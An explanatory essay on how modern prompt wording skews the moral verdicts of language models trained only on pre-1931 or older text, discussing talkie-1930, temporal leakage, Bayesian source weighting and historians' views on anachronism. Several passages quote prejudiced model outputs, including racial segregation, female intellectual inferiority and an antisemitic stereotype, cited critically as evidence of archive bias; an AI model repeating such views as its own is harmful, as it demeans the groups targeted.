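# Present-day wording in prompts that test language models trained on older text

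## Language models that stop at a date, and the questions put to them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Most language models learn largely from the web, but a few groups have built models that learn only from old books and newspapers. Researchers ask these models moral questions, hoping to learn how people in an earlier period judged things. The people writing the questions live now, and their wording can pull the answers toward the present.

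In 1936 the polling organization Gallup asked, "Do you approve of a married woman earning money in business or industry ..." In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put the same issue to a model whose training text ended in 1930. They rewrote the question as an unfinished sentence about a wife "taking a paying job" although her husband can support the household without her wages. The sentence breaks off after "is", and the model completes it with a judgment and then a reason.

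Both versions concern the same act, but Gallup asked individual people whether they approved, while the unfinished sentence invites a general remark like those in a magazine article or a sermon. It also replaces "business or industry" with "a paying job". Someone writing the question today without thinking about the period might ask whether it is sexist to expect a wife to stay at home, which moves the judgment from the woman's job to the expectations of the people around her. Researchers could measure how much each of these changes affects the answer, but so far hardly anyone has.

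### How a model comes to stop at a date

A *cutoff model* is a language model trained from scratch only on text dated before a chosen day. It is also called a historical model or a vintage model.

Telling an existing chatbot to answer as if the year were 1913 would be far cheaper than training a model only on older text, but the chatbot has already been trained on text from the years since. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed, and they hold that no prompt fully removes such hindsight. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* likewise says that telling a present-day model to "go back" to 2005 produces "a kind of historical blur", text that is plausible line by line but doesn't match its supposed date.

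The builders therefore train their models from scratch. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) and a cutoff of 1913. They gathered about 54 billion tokens of English, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly 98 percent came from digitized books in Harvard's library, with small additions from Parliament, the Royal Society and the Old Bailey criminal court. They removed any later additions to the texts that they could find. They also derived the model's vocabulary of tokens from the old text, to keep modern words out. Then they trained the network to predict each next token, going over the whole collection a little more than two and a half times. The collection runs from 1700 to 1913, but most of it dates from the nineteenth century, so the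 cutoff gives the latest possible date of the material rather than a typical one.

The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. It handles a question as the opening of a document, so the wording of that opening strongly affects the output. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models built from pre-1918 text, gives two examples. After the newspaper phrase "We are informed from Warsaw that", one model produced a birth notice. After the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the same model produced a column in the style of a population study, with invented and contradictory figures for the number of Jews in the province, and a smaller model produced the antisemitic stereotype of the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the prompt had named the topic, *Wieszcz-XIX* concludes only that such discourse can be elicited and leaves open how often it would appear unprompted.

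An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further on examples of requests and responses, so that it answers a prompt instead of continuing it. Most people find this version much easier to question. The extra training can also introduce present-day language, because nobody before 1913 wrote examples for a chatbot, and the convenient substitute is text from a present-day model. Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM in both base and instruction-tuned forms, and took the wording of the responses in their tuning examples from pre-1913 documents.

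Other groups have made similar models. Göttlich and colleagues, economic historians in Zurich, built the Ranke-4B family of models. Luo and colleagues report that its training data contains 80 billion tokens and that its cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the method to Classical Chinese.

### talkie-1930

Much of what researchers and users have reported about questioning cutoff models concerns talkie-1930, which came out in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States, not because the date is significant in moral history.

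All of this text was originally on paper, and scanning it introduced transcription errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but the team found that it inserted modern facts into the old texts.

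The team also built a *modern twin* of talkie, with the same architecture and amount of training computation but trained on present-day web text. The talkie model listing offers the twin "for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models". Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests on average, though the two come close on basic language understanding and arithmetic. When the team removed the knowledge questions that would make no sense in 1930, the gap on knowledge tests roughly halved. A good part of talkie's apparent weakness therefore came from the questions, and a test written for modern models can be badly misleading when given to an old one. But these were factual tests, and the team removed questions rather than rewording them, so the result cannot show how a change in wording alone affects a moral verdict.

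The chat version is the one most people talk to. Levine and colleagues knew that ready-made chat examples would bring in modern knowledge and manners, so they began with reference works whose layout already resembles request and response: etiquette manuals (such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* of 1859), letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. They extracted pairs of instructions and responses from these works and trained the base model on them.

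That did not make talkie good enough at following instructions, and two further rounds used present-day models made by Anthropic. In the first, talkie answered a range of artificial requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and a training technique called direct preference optimization made the preferred ones more likely. On requests held back from training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. In the last round, the team generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, kept the better ones, and trained talkie on those.

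The team acknowledges that this "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After the judging stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the numbered lists of web journalism. Claude was rating how well the answers followed instructions, and nobody set out to modernize talkie's morals. It is unknown whether the ratings also changed its moral judgments, but the listicles show that rating a model on one trait can change another.

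The old manuals also affected the chat version. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, argues that the base model covers the 1920s well while the chat persona "sits much closer to the late Victorian parlor". If that is right, the chat version combines manners from the 1850s with habits of answering from 2026. A researcher who wants a judgment from around 1930 has good reason to put the question to the base model too.

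The April announcement promised a larger talkie at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, with release hoped for in the summer, and Res Obscura also reported that a bigger model was in training. No larger model seems to have come out. In mid-September, Levine and colleagues still had the same promise on their page, and a study by Yakura and colleagues from that month used the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Text from after the date

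Builders don't fully achieve the cutoff they aim for. *Temporal leakage* is text or influence from after the cutoff date that gets into a model through its data or its later training. Some of it comes from documents with the wrong date in the catalog, and some from new editions of old books that include a modern introduction or footnotes. Library stamps and scanning notices add smaller amounts of later text. Luo and colleagues mention a model of London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

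talkie has leaks too, despite a filter meant to catch anachronisms. Levine and colleagues print a question about who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he signed. The reply named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed laws from the New Deal, his program against the Depression. The details are shaky: the answer ended Roosevelt's presidency in 1937, eight years early, and put the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 in 1935. The team's text attributes this knowledge to the earlier 7-billion-parameter version, though the caption to the exchange gives the 13-billion one. Of the larger model the team reports that it also has some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

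There is a way to test a cutoff in bulk. One gives the model short descriptions of historical events and measures how improbable the model finds the words. The usual unit is bits per byte:

surprise = −ln *p*(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Here *p*(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole description, and dividing by its length makes long and short descriptions comparable. Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after the cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise in cutoff models, while surprise stayed comparatively flat in a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B.

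These curves are good evidence that the cutoffs are broadly real, but they are averages and can hide individual leaks. The curve for talkie rises even though the model can name Roosevelt. Leaks that affect moral questions may be harder to spot than a president's name. A modern preface about women's rights that slipped into the training data could influence an answer without leaving a date in it, and modern wording in the question may make this more likely.

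### Why people want an era's judgment

The idea came from psychology, when few such models existed. Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed that behavioral scientists use the models to study people who are no longer alive to take part in experiments. They hoped to learn about the "collective mentality" of past writers, a phrase that *Chronologic* (2026) quotes with some caution. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes another of their phrases, "faux individuals", for the simulated people whose responses would stand in for those of past societies. Varnum has since acknowledged the bias in the surviving record, and suggested to Scientific American that researchers might weight the responses to correct for it, or compare them with other historical evidence.

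Historians and economists have plenty of writing but almost no quantitative data on attitudes from before regular opinion polling began. Yakura and colleagues point out that Gallup's questions begin in 1935 and those of the General Social Survey, the other long American series they used, in 1972. Göttlich and colleagues hope that cutoff models will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs further back, and they report that such models reproduce the normative judgments of a period more reliably than prompting does. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* disputes how far this can go, arguing that the models represent surviving archives rather than populations.

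Yakura and colleagues used period judgments for a different purpose, to see how they affect people today. Most people believe that morals have declined. The team asked 240 adults in the United States and Britain to guess how a model would complete moral sentences. About half the participants guessed for talkie and the rest for GPT-5.5. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, enough to eliminate the perceived decline, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

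The participants were reacting to verdicts produced by questions that present-day researchers had written, so the wording of those questions matters. The team warns that choices about prompting and the selection of answers "can manufacture the contrast the study then reports as a finding".

There is also a proposal to use cutoff models as a fixed reference for human values, against which to compare later judgments.

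### What makes a question anachronistic

A prompt has *anachronistic framing* when it uses words, concepts, evaluative terms or a conversational setting that the model's period lacked or used differently. Such prompts often combine several of these.

The clearest case is a prompt containing a word that did not exist before the model's cutoff date. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, a blog post with the same title as the team's report, describes asking talkie for "an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a computer image format from around 2000. Talkie replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860", described the pelican's position on the saddle, and added that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback on the banks of the Rhine. Nothing in the reply showed that the request had failed. The failure is easy to catch here, but a moral question containing an unknown word could get an equally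 fluent reply that would look like a verdict.

A concept can be out of place even when every word is old. One topic Yakura and colleagues took from the General Social Survey is the employment of an openly homosexual teacher. "Openly", "homosexual" and "teacher" were all in print before 1931. But the phrase describes someone who has made a sexual identity public and expects to go on working, and text of that period probably contains few such people. A model may complete the sentence by treating the case as a scandal or a crime, and so judge a somewhat different situation from the one the survey question was meant to describe.

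Evaluative terms are risky because they often look familiar. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is "problematic" for a father to choose his daughter's husband. Today the word expresses mild disapproval. In 1930 it mostly meant doubtful or unsettled, so an answer of "no" might mean only that the matter was clear. For a newer word such as "sexist", the model has no established sense to rely on.

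The setting of a chat prompt is also modern. A stranger of no stated age or position puts a question to an assistant that is ready to discuss anything. In questions printed before 1931, the parties usually had a known relation, as when a reader wrote to a newspaper or a child recited a catechism, and this helped determine what sort of answer was fitting. Gallup's 1936 wording is closer to talkie's date than anything a chat user would type, but it has a milder version of the same problem. It comes from interviews in which a pollster recorded whether each person privately approved of something in order to calculate a national percentage, and Gallup began those interviews only after talkie's text had ended.

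## What could count as an era's judgment

If someone asks talkie whether it is wrong to refuse a man a job because of his sexual orientation, the model will produce an answer, probably a fluent one. But the question assumes that everybody has a sexual orientation, that it is a lasting trait separate from anything the person does, and that an employer who acts on it is unfair in much the same way as one who turns away Catholics. Few people writing before 1931 assumed all of that, so it isn't obvious that a "yes" or a "no" would reflect the views of 1930.

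Göttlich and colleagues end their case for historical models with Steve Jobs's 1985 hope that software might one day let us "ask Aristotle a question and get an answer". By then, philosophers and historians had argued for decades about what happens when someone asks an old author a new question.

### Questions the period could not have asked

R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and archaeologist, developed what he called a logic of question and answer during the First World War. He held that you can't tell what someone means from the sentence alone, because you also need to know which question the person was answering. In one of his examples, a car won't start, and the driver takes out the first spark plug, tests it and says it is all right. The remark correctly answers "Is this plug the trouble?" but doesn't answer "Why won't my car go?"

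On Collingwood's account, two statements contradict each other only if they answer the same question. This matters when comparing moral verdicts across time. Suppose a model trained on pre-1931 text completes a sentence with "wrong", and a survey respondent today says "not wrong". The two answers are comparable, and show a change in moral opinion, only if they address the same question.

Collingwood thought the philosophers around him made this mistake constantly. They translated a Greek word as "ought" and then found fault with the Greeks' theory of moral obligation. He compared them to a man who is convinced that the Greek word for "trireme" means "steamer" and concludes that the Greeks had muddled ideas about steamers. A reader who treats a 1920s doctor's account of "sexual inversion" as a poor theory of sexual orientation would be making the same kind of mistake. The doctor was more likely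 asking whether his patient was ill and could be cured.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer adopted much of this in *Truth and Method* (1960), but he pointed out that the historian often has only the text itself from which to work out the question. Collingwood had used the example of the Battle of Trafalgar, where historians can work out Nelson's plan from the course of the battle because the plan succeeded, but can't work out the losing side's plan that way. The difficulty is greater with a language model, because when talkie completes a sentence, no author has a question in mind. The writers of its training text had many different questions in mind. A researcher can only examine the reply, especially any reason it includes, and work out which of the period's questions it would fit.

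In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, criticized his fellow historians for finding later doctrines in earlier authors. Marsilius of Padua, writing in the fourteenth century, had contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people, and modern scholars debated whether he held a doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner pointed out that the passage derives from Aristotle and isn't about political freedom. The later doctrine grew out of a reading of Roman history that first appeared some two centuries after Marsilius died. Skinner criticized the scholars who answered "no" as much as those who answered "yes", because both groups had searched the text for a position in a debate that Marsilius could not have joined.

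A "no" from a model needs the same care. If talkie replies that the employer does nothing wrong, the reply doesn't show that writers in 1930 opposed equal treatment for gay workers. Skinner wrote that "failing presupposes trying," and similarly, writers can't reject a principle that nobody has put to them. A few reformers of the time did argue against punishing homosexual acts, but a rule against discrimination in hiring is a different proposal, and hardly anyone was making it.

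Skinner made the sweeping claim that there "simply are no perennial problems in philosophy". Others have resisted it. Mark Bevir, in *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, accepts that studying the language around a text is a valuable rule of thumb but denies that understanding depends on it. Skinner kept the claim when he revised his essays for a 2002 collection, and *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, a critique of those essays, calls it the book's most arresting contention.

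Skinner's conclusion looks too strong for everyday morals. A magazine reader in 1930 who wondered whether a wife should take a paid job when her husband earned enough was asking nearly the same question Gallup asked in 1936, and people can still ask it now. Skinner's argument is strongest where a question depends on a doctrine that someone had to invent, as the question about sexual orientation does.

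In the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006), the philosopher of science Ian Hacking argued that when experts classify people, they sometimes create new ways of living. He thought that being a high-functioning autistic person "was not a way to be a person" in 1950, meaning that nobody understood themselves or dealt with family and employers in those terms. He distinguished this from the claim that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, which he called absolutely false.

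Men and women who loved their own sex existed in 1930. It is harder to say whether homosexuality was then a way to be a person, and the answer probably differed between Berlin and a small town in Ohio. Hacking traces its medical classification to the late nineteenth century, when the law also became active in punishing it, and credits gay pride and the movements before it with giving homosexuals control over how they were classified. Text from before 1931 therefore contains a kind of person for the model to judge, but mostly as described by doctors and courts. Those descriptions are very different from the openly homosexual teacher in the General Social Survey.

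In an earlier essay with the same title, Hacking made a similar argument about actions. He borrowed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people act intentionally "under a description", and reasoned that nobody can intend to act under a description that doesn't exist yet. A clerk in 1930 could tell his employer that he loved a man, but he could not "come out" in today's sense of the phrase.

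Metapsychology's review of *Historical Ontology*, where Hacking reprinted the essay, objects that he misread Anscombe. Her point was that someone who greets a friend by waving performs a single action, which we can describe as moving, waving or greeting. If the review is right, more judgments about the past are possible. An employer who dismissed a clerk for living with another man did something that people in 1930 could see and judge, whatever they called it, so a question about that dismissal can get an answer from the period. "Discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation" describes the same event in terms the period lacked, and those terms already imply that the employer was wrong.

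### The case for asking in present-day terms

Historians can't simply give up their own vocabulary. Skinner conceded that nobody reads an old author without some expectation of what the author must have been saying. Later concepts also often help historians see patterns that the people who wrote the records had not put together. By Hacking's account, doctors introduced the modern concept of child abuse around 1960. A historian studying the 1920s who refused to use it would have to treat beatings, neglect and sexual assault as separate subjects, as the police, charities and churches of the time often did, and might never notice what connected them. People in the 1920s certainly had opinions about beating a child, so it is still meaningful to ask how they judged what we call child abuse.

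Gadamer went further, holding that a reader's own standpoint makes understanding possible. He calls everything that someone can see from a particular standpoint a *horizon*. Horizons shift as people move, so no culture is ever sealed inside one. A reader cannot enter a past horizon by leaving his own behind, because he has to bring himself along to put himself in another person's position. Understanding is therefore a "fusion of horizons". The reader sketches the past outlook as different from his own, and in grasping it he has already taken it into a wider view. Distance in time can even help, because prejudices peculiar to one moment die away. If Gadamer is right, it is confused to want the outlook of 1930 with nothing of the present mixed in, and better training data would not provide it.

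Ted Underwood and colleagues apply the argument to chatbots in *Chronologic*, their September 2026 benchmark of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. They argue that historical models will have to "lose some of their purity" to converse with living people. They also suspect that the first convincing historical chatbots will come from models that reflect more on what they are doing, and that keeping a model ignorant of later events may not be the way to build one. This has some merit. Only a model that knows both vocabularies could recognize that a question about sexual orientation has no exact counterpart in 1930, explain this, and offer the closest one.

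But Gadamer doesn't excuse every question. In *Truth and Method* he calls a question wrongly put if it keeps false presuppositions and so prevents any real decision, and slanted if there is a real question behind it but it points in the wrong direction. The question about sexual orientation is probably slanted, because the real question behind it is how people treated men known to love other men. Gadamer also warns that readers can absorb another person's thought so completely into their own that they no longer see how it differs.

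Fusion also requires readers to be willing to revise their own assumptions and to change the question when it doesn't suit the text. A historian may do that over months of reading letters, but a researcher who sends one fixed prompt to a model ten thousand times and counts the verdicts does not. The model doesn't either, because its parameters stay the same throughout a conversation. Any fusion happens in the reader, or happened earlier, when the builders trained the model to chat. For talkie, that training included ratings by Claude, which does not really fit Gadamer's idea of a meeting of past and present.

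His argument makes a good case for using historical chatbots for conversation, in a classroom for instance, but a much weaker one for using them for measurement. Anyone who wants to compare 1930 with 2026 has to know how much present-day thinking the question introduced, even if the amount can never be zero.

### Whose judgment it would be

Even when a question is free of anachronism, it can be unclear whose views the answer represents. Res Obscura's essay on talkie opens by inviting the reader to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". Thierry Poibeau's paper *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* proposes a *validity ladder* for deciding how much of that anyone may claim. The ladder separates textual, discursive and population-level claims.

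Attitudes to working wives can illustrate all three kinds of claim. A textual claim would be that, in the text that trained the model, sentences about wives taking paid jobs tend to continue with disapproval. A discursive claim is about how people discussed the matter in public, for example that American magazine writers and preachers of the 1920s treated a wife's wages as something that needed an excuse. A population-level claim would be that most Americans in 1930 disapproved of wives taking paid jobs.

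Each broader claim needs evidence from outside the model. To infer public discussion from the documents, a researcher has to know which kinds of writing survived and in what proportions. To infer what the population thought, the researcher also has to know how far people who never published agreed with those who did.

In July 2026, Polay, Farr and Jack, doctoral students in history and computer science at Canadian universities, criticized talkie on these grounds in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. They argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate the English-language print talkie was trained on, so that it speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". Much of what people wrote was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitized, and most digitized handwriting has not been transcribed. Five months before the release, Farr asked two of talkie's makers about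 their choice of texts, and recalls that they showed only vague interest. The makers have not released their list of sources, so nobody outside the team can measure how skewed the collection is.

One published reply shows the problem. Someone asked talkie's chat version whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It said no, because the association would harm the child, and added that "Black and white should be kept separate". The question didn't mention the parent's race, but the reply is plainly that of a white parent. Black Americans in 1930 had children, colleges and newspapers of their own, and many would have answered differently. Their writing presumably made up a small part of the model's training data.

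Polay and colleagues also quote a reply that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually", and they attribute that view largely to the white elite. This goes beyond their evidence. No poll from 1930 shows how many farmhands or factory workers would have agreed, and a narrow archive makes it hard to tell whether people outside it shared a prejudice.

The people who build and study these models largely accept the criticism. Yakura and colleagues write that no one should treat such a model as a person sampled from a historical population, and that scanning, the choice of texts and training can compound the bias of the archive. Göttlich and colleagues repeat Ahmad's warning that the models are "algorithmic condensations of historically contingent archives". Underwood and colleagues say that testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark,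 which would be very difficult to build.

Even the published elite disagreed. One question in *Chronologic* is how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had taken the lead, and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. A British government commission had written in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. Both accounts are in English and were published well before talkie's cutoff. A model asked for the period's view, without being told whose, will give one account or blend the two.

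A model can still be evidence about what people published. *TimeCapsule* (2026), a paper on using such models to make sense of history, denies that its model "knows" the Victorian era and treats the weights as representing patterns in nineteenth-century text. This modest claim is useful because legislators, clergymen and editors read and wrote those texts, and what they took to be respectable opinion affected other people's lives.

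Underwood and colleagues sketch a study of this kind. A researcher would take advice from a conduct book of 1910 and measure the probability a model assigns to each piece when the prompt names different years, countries or genres. Behavior that was officially disreputable might turn out to be normal in novels. The result would support a claim about discourse, which the researcher could check against the books. No model they tested was yet accurate enough to provide a firm basis for such a study.

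### A view, a nearby view or none

Before counting a reply as a verdict, a researcher can ask what the period's own writing contains on the matter.

Sometimes people in the period had views on the question being asked. Writers before 1931 argued over whether wives should take paid work, in words close to those of the question, so a model's reply can be evidence about that argument. If people held several views, as they did about Macaulay, researchers should report whose view they asked the model for.

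Very often an era had a view only on a nearby question, as with sexual orientation. English writers before 1931 discussed whether homosexuality was an illness and whether the law should punish homosexual acts, but they wrote little or nothing about whether an employer should disregard a worker's orientation. A researcher could defend the claim that published writers commonly treated homosexual acts as a vice or a sickness, but the claim that people in 1930 approved of discrimination by sexual orientation concerns a question they were not discussing. The reason given after a model's verdict is often the best clue to which question the model answered. For example, if talkie's reason for siding with the employer is that the man might corrupt the younger clerks, its answer is about danger to the young.

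Sometimes the period had no view. Before 1931, no surgeon could transplant a human heart and no doctor defined death by the loss of brain function, so text from that time can't contain an opinion on taking a beating heart from a brain-dead patient. It does contain opinions on dissecting corpses and on hastening death. A present-day reader could work out what those opinions imply for the transplant, but the conclusion would be partly the reader's own. The difference between a nearby view and no view is a matter of degree, and depends on how much the reader has to infer.

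A model will continue an unfinished sentence whether or not writers of the period ever considered the matter, and its output gives little warning when they hadn't. If the probabilities divide evenly between "right" and "wrong", the writers may have disagreed, or the model may have had no relevant text to learn from. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions to test whether a model can express uncertainty or decline to answer when an answer would require knowledge the period lacked, but a stem that demands a verdict doesn't allow the model to decline.

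Searching the old texts directly helps, but a search that finds nothing is ambiguous. Collingwood observed that people stop asking a question once everybody accepts an answer, so people in a given period may have printed least about the things they were surest of. If a researcher finds no discussion before 1931 of whether a child may refuse a kiss from an aunt, it may be that nobody could have asked the question, or that nobody thought it worth asking. Family letters and memoirs might show which explanation is right.

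## How the wording of a prompt can change the answer

Even when people in a period held a clear view of some practice, a cutoff model may not reproduce it, because its output depends on what sort of document the prompt could belong to. The model tends to continue "My dear Margaret, you ask whether you ought" as a letter of advice, and "Resolved, that" as the minutes of a meeting. "What are your thoughts on gender roles?" resembles very little that was printed before 1931, so the model draws on the closest text in its training data.

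A prompt is therefore evidence about its own source, and modern wording can mislead a model by pointing to the wrong one.

### The answer as a sum over sources

The theory is older than most cutoff models. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that because documents are coherent over long stretches, a model has to infer some hidden property of the whole document to predict the next word well, and that it can do the same with a prompt. They demonstrated this on a small artificial dataset. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, similarly argued that a model can infer features of the person likely to have written a text, and that these features then influence what it generates.

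For questions about the past, the hidden property that matters most is the period the text comes from. The probability of an answer is then a sum:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(*z* | prompt) · *p*(answer | prompt, *z*)

The left side is the probability that the model gives a certain answer after a certain prompt. On the right, *z* is a possible source period, and Σ adds up the terms for all periods. *p*(*z* | prompt) is the weight given to period *z* once the prompt is known. *p*(answer | prompt, *z*) is the probability of the answer if the text comes from that period.

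The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

*p*(*z* | prompt) ∝ *p*(*z*) · *p*(prompt | *z*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A period gets more weight if it supplied more of the training text, *p*(*z*), and if the wording of the prompt is more common in text from that period, *p*(prompt | *z*).

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives an earlier version of the sum, in which the answer depends only on the hidden property. Keeping the prompt in the last term lets the wording also affect the answer directly, even when the hidden property stays the same. For example, "Is it unwise?" and "Is it wicked?" might get different answers in a 1925 magazine, although both questions fit that magazine.

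### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model's training text should stop at the end of 1930, but 1 percent of it comes from later decades. Writers who judge a certain practice approve of it 10 percent of the time in the period text and 95 percent of the time in the later text. If a question's wording is equally common in both, the weights stay at 99 and 1 percent, so the probability of an approving answer is 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 11 percent.

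Now the researcher rewrites the question with a phrase that is 200 times as common in the later text. The weight of the later text becomes 0.01 × 200 = 2, against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the period text. The later text's share is therefore 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 67 percent. Approval rises to 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.10, which is also about 67 percent, by coincidence.

Without any leaked text, the phrase has nothing to select. Two hundred times zero is zero, and approval stays at 10 percent.

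When a question is worded neutrally, without the phrase, the leak changes approval by less than one percentage point, so a researcher who checked the model with neutral questions would probably find nothing wrong. A much smaller leak can still matter. An audit in *Lüshi-1840* found at least four books in the Classical Chinese collection, making up 0.05 percent of the text, that were apparently written after the 1840 cutoff. It also found later prefaces and editors' notes but did not total them. If only 0.05 percent of the text in the invented example were late, the same phrase would still raise approval from 10 to about 18 percent. None of the tests that *Lüshi-1840* ran on the model itself exposed the late material.

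Several mildly modern phrases can together count as much as one strongly modern phrase. If two phrases are each 14 times more common in later text and occur independently of each other, together they count almost as much as the single phrase in the example.

### How well this describes real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula of this kind on present-day chat models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts containing up to 128 sample exchanges whose answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer a further yes-or-no question in character. As the number of exchanges grew, the model's behavior changed slowly, then suddenly, and then leveled off.

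Bayes' rule explains this shape. Each piece of evidence adds to the log odds, but the same addition changes a probability near zero only slightly and a probability near one half much more. In the data, later examples counted for less than earlier ones, and the predictions of a Bayesian model that allowed for this had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. If cutoff models behave similarly, a prompt may contain several modern words with no visible effect, and adding one more may then change the answer.

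A single line in a prompt can also change who appears to be writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model wrote one-sentence news summaries under 22 personas, each set by one line beginning "You are". When asked under each persona whether it had written a given summary, the model gave its highest scores to summaries written under that same persona.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a model inferring a date. The test used ten prompts, such as a story opening that breaks off after "The year is", to make models name the current year. The base version of the small model OLMo2-1B gave different years depending only on the wording, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts.

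The team also measured the date implied by a model's grammar. After "In 1960 there", a present-day model predicts "was". The implied date is the first year for which "is", "will" and similar forms become more probable than the past tense. This date stayed much the same when the team varied the sentence. Across 13 base models, it fell on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

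When the team told a chat-trained version of OLMo2-1B that the current year was some other year, the year the model named changed in 94.6 percent of 351 cases, but the year implied by its verbs changed in only 1.7 percent. Some newer models did better on the verbs and others did not, and the best matched the stated year only 53 percent of the time. The two years would have changed together if the prompt had selected a single source period that determined everything else. Similarly, a date in a prompt may make a model refer to 1930 without making its judgments typical of that year.

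More generally, the formula is better for predicting which way an answer will move than how far. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether language models revise their beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule. Those tests concern reasoning about the kind of evidence scientists use, and a model might fail them while still inferring the source of a text quite well.

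All these tests used models trained on present-day text, so applying the account to the moral verdicts of cutoff models is conjecture. The conjecture is reasonable because cutoff models also learn by next-word prediction. But talkie learned from far less text than most present-day models, and much of that text contains scanning errors, so talkie may be worse at picking up faint clues about a document's source.

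### Wording that favors the latest decades

Modern wording can shift an answer even in a model with no leaks, because old text covers many decades and some phrases appear mainly in the last of them. The phrase "birth control", for example, came into use in 1914 with the American campaigner Margaret Sanger, while earlier writers used "the prevention of conception". In a collection that ends in 1930, "birth control" appears in about seventeen years of text, and much of the writing that uses it is by Sanger's supporters and opponents.

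Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the relevant text dates from after 1914 and expresses approval 30 percent of the time, while the older text does so 5 percent of the time. A question that fits both equally well gives 12.5 percent approval, but one that fits only the newer text gives 30 percent. That second figure still comes entirely from text from before 1931. It may be the better answer if the researcher wanted the view of the late 1920s, but it is wrong if reported as the view of the whole collection.

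It isn't clear which date a cutoff model uses as the present when the wording gives no hint. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, the present implied by a model's verb tenses depended on its training data. For OLMo2-1B, it moved from 2021 to 2023 when a second stage of training changed the mix of text. A similar test could give TypewriterLM, whose training text is mostly from the nineteenth century, openings such as "In 1880 there" with different years to find the year at which the tense changes. Repeating the test with a modern phrase before each opening would show whether the change comes at a later year.

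### Words that carry a verdict or another meaning

An evaluative word in a question can lead a model toward a particular answer. Someone who writes "Is it not cruel to send a child into the mill?" has usually decided that it is, and tends to say so in the next sentence. "Is it not wholesome for a boy to earn his bread?" makes the opposite view more likely. Both questions could have appeared in print in 1890, so this effect can occur without leaked text or a shift between decades. It changes the last term of the formula, the probability of an answer within a given period.

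Models can also repeat a prompt's words without following the prompt. When Yakura and colleagues told talkie's base version to avoid circular reasoning, its completions repeated words from the instruction, but the reasoning stayed circular. They decided to leave moral vocabulary out of their unfinished sentences so that the model had to supply the evaluative word.

A word whose modern meaning is unfamiliar to the model causes a different problem, because the model may continue as if the word had its older meaning. For example, someone might ask a model trained on text up to 1930 whether a gay man should teach young children. In much of that text "gay" means "cheerful", so the model could well answer yes on the ground that children like a cheerful teacher, and the answer would look like tolerance of homosexuality.

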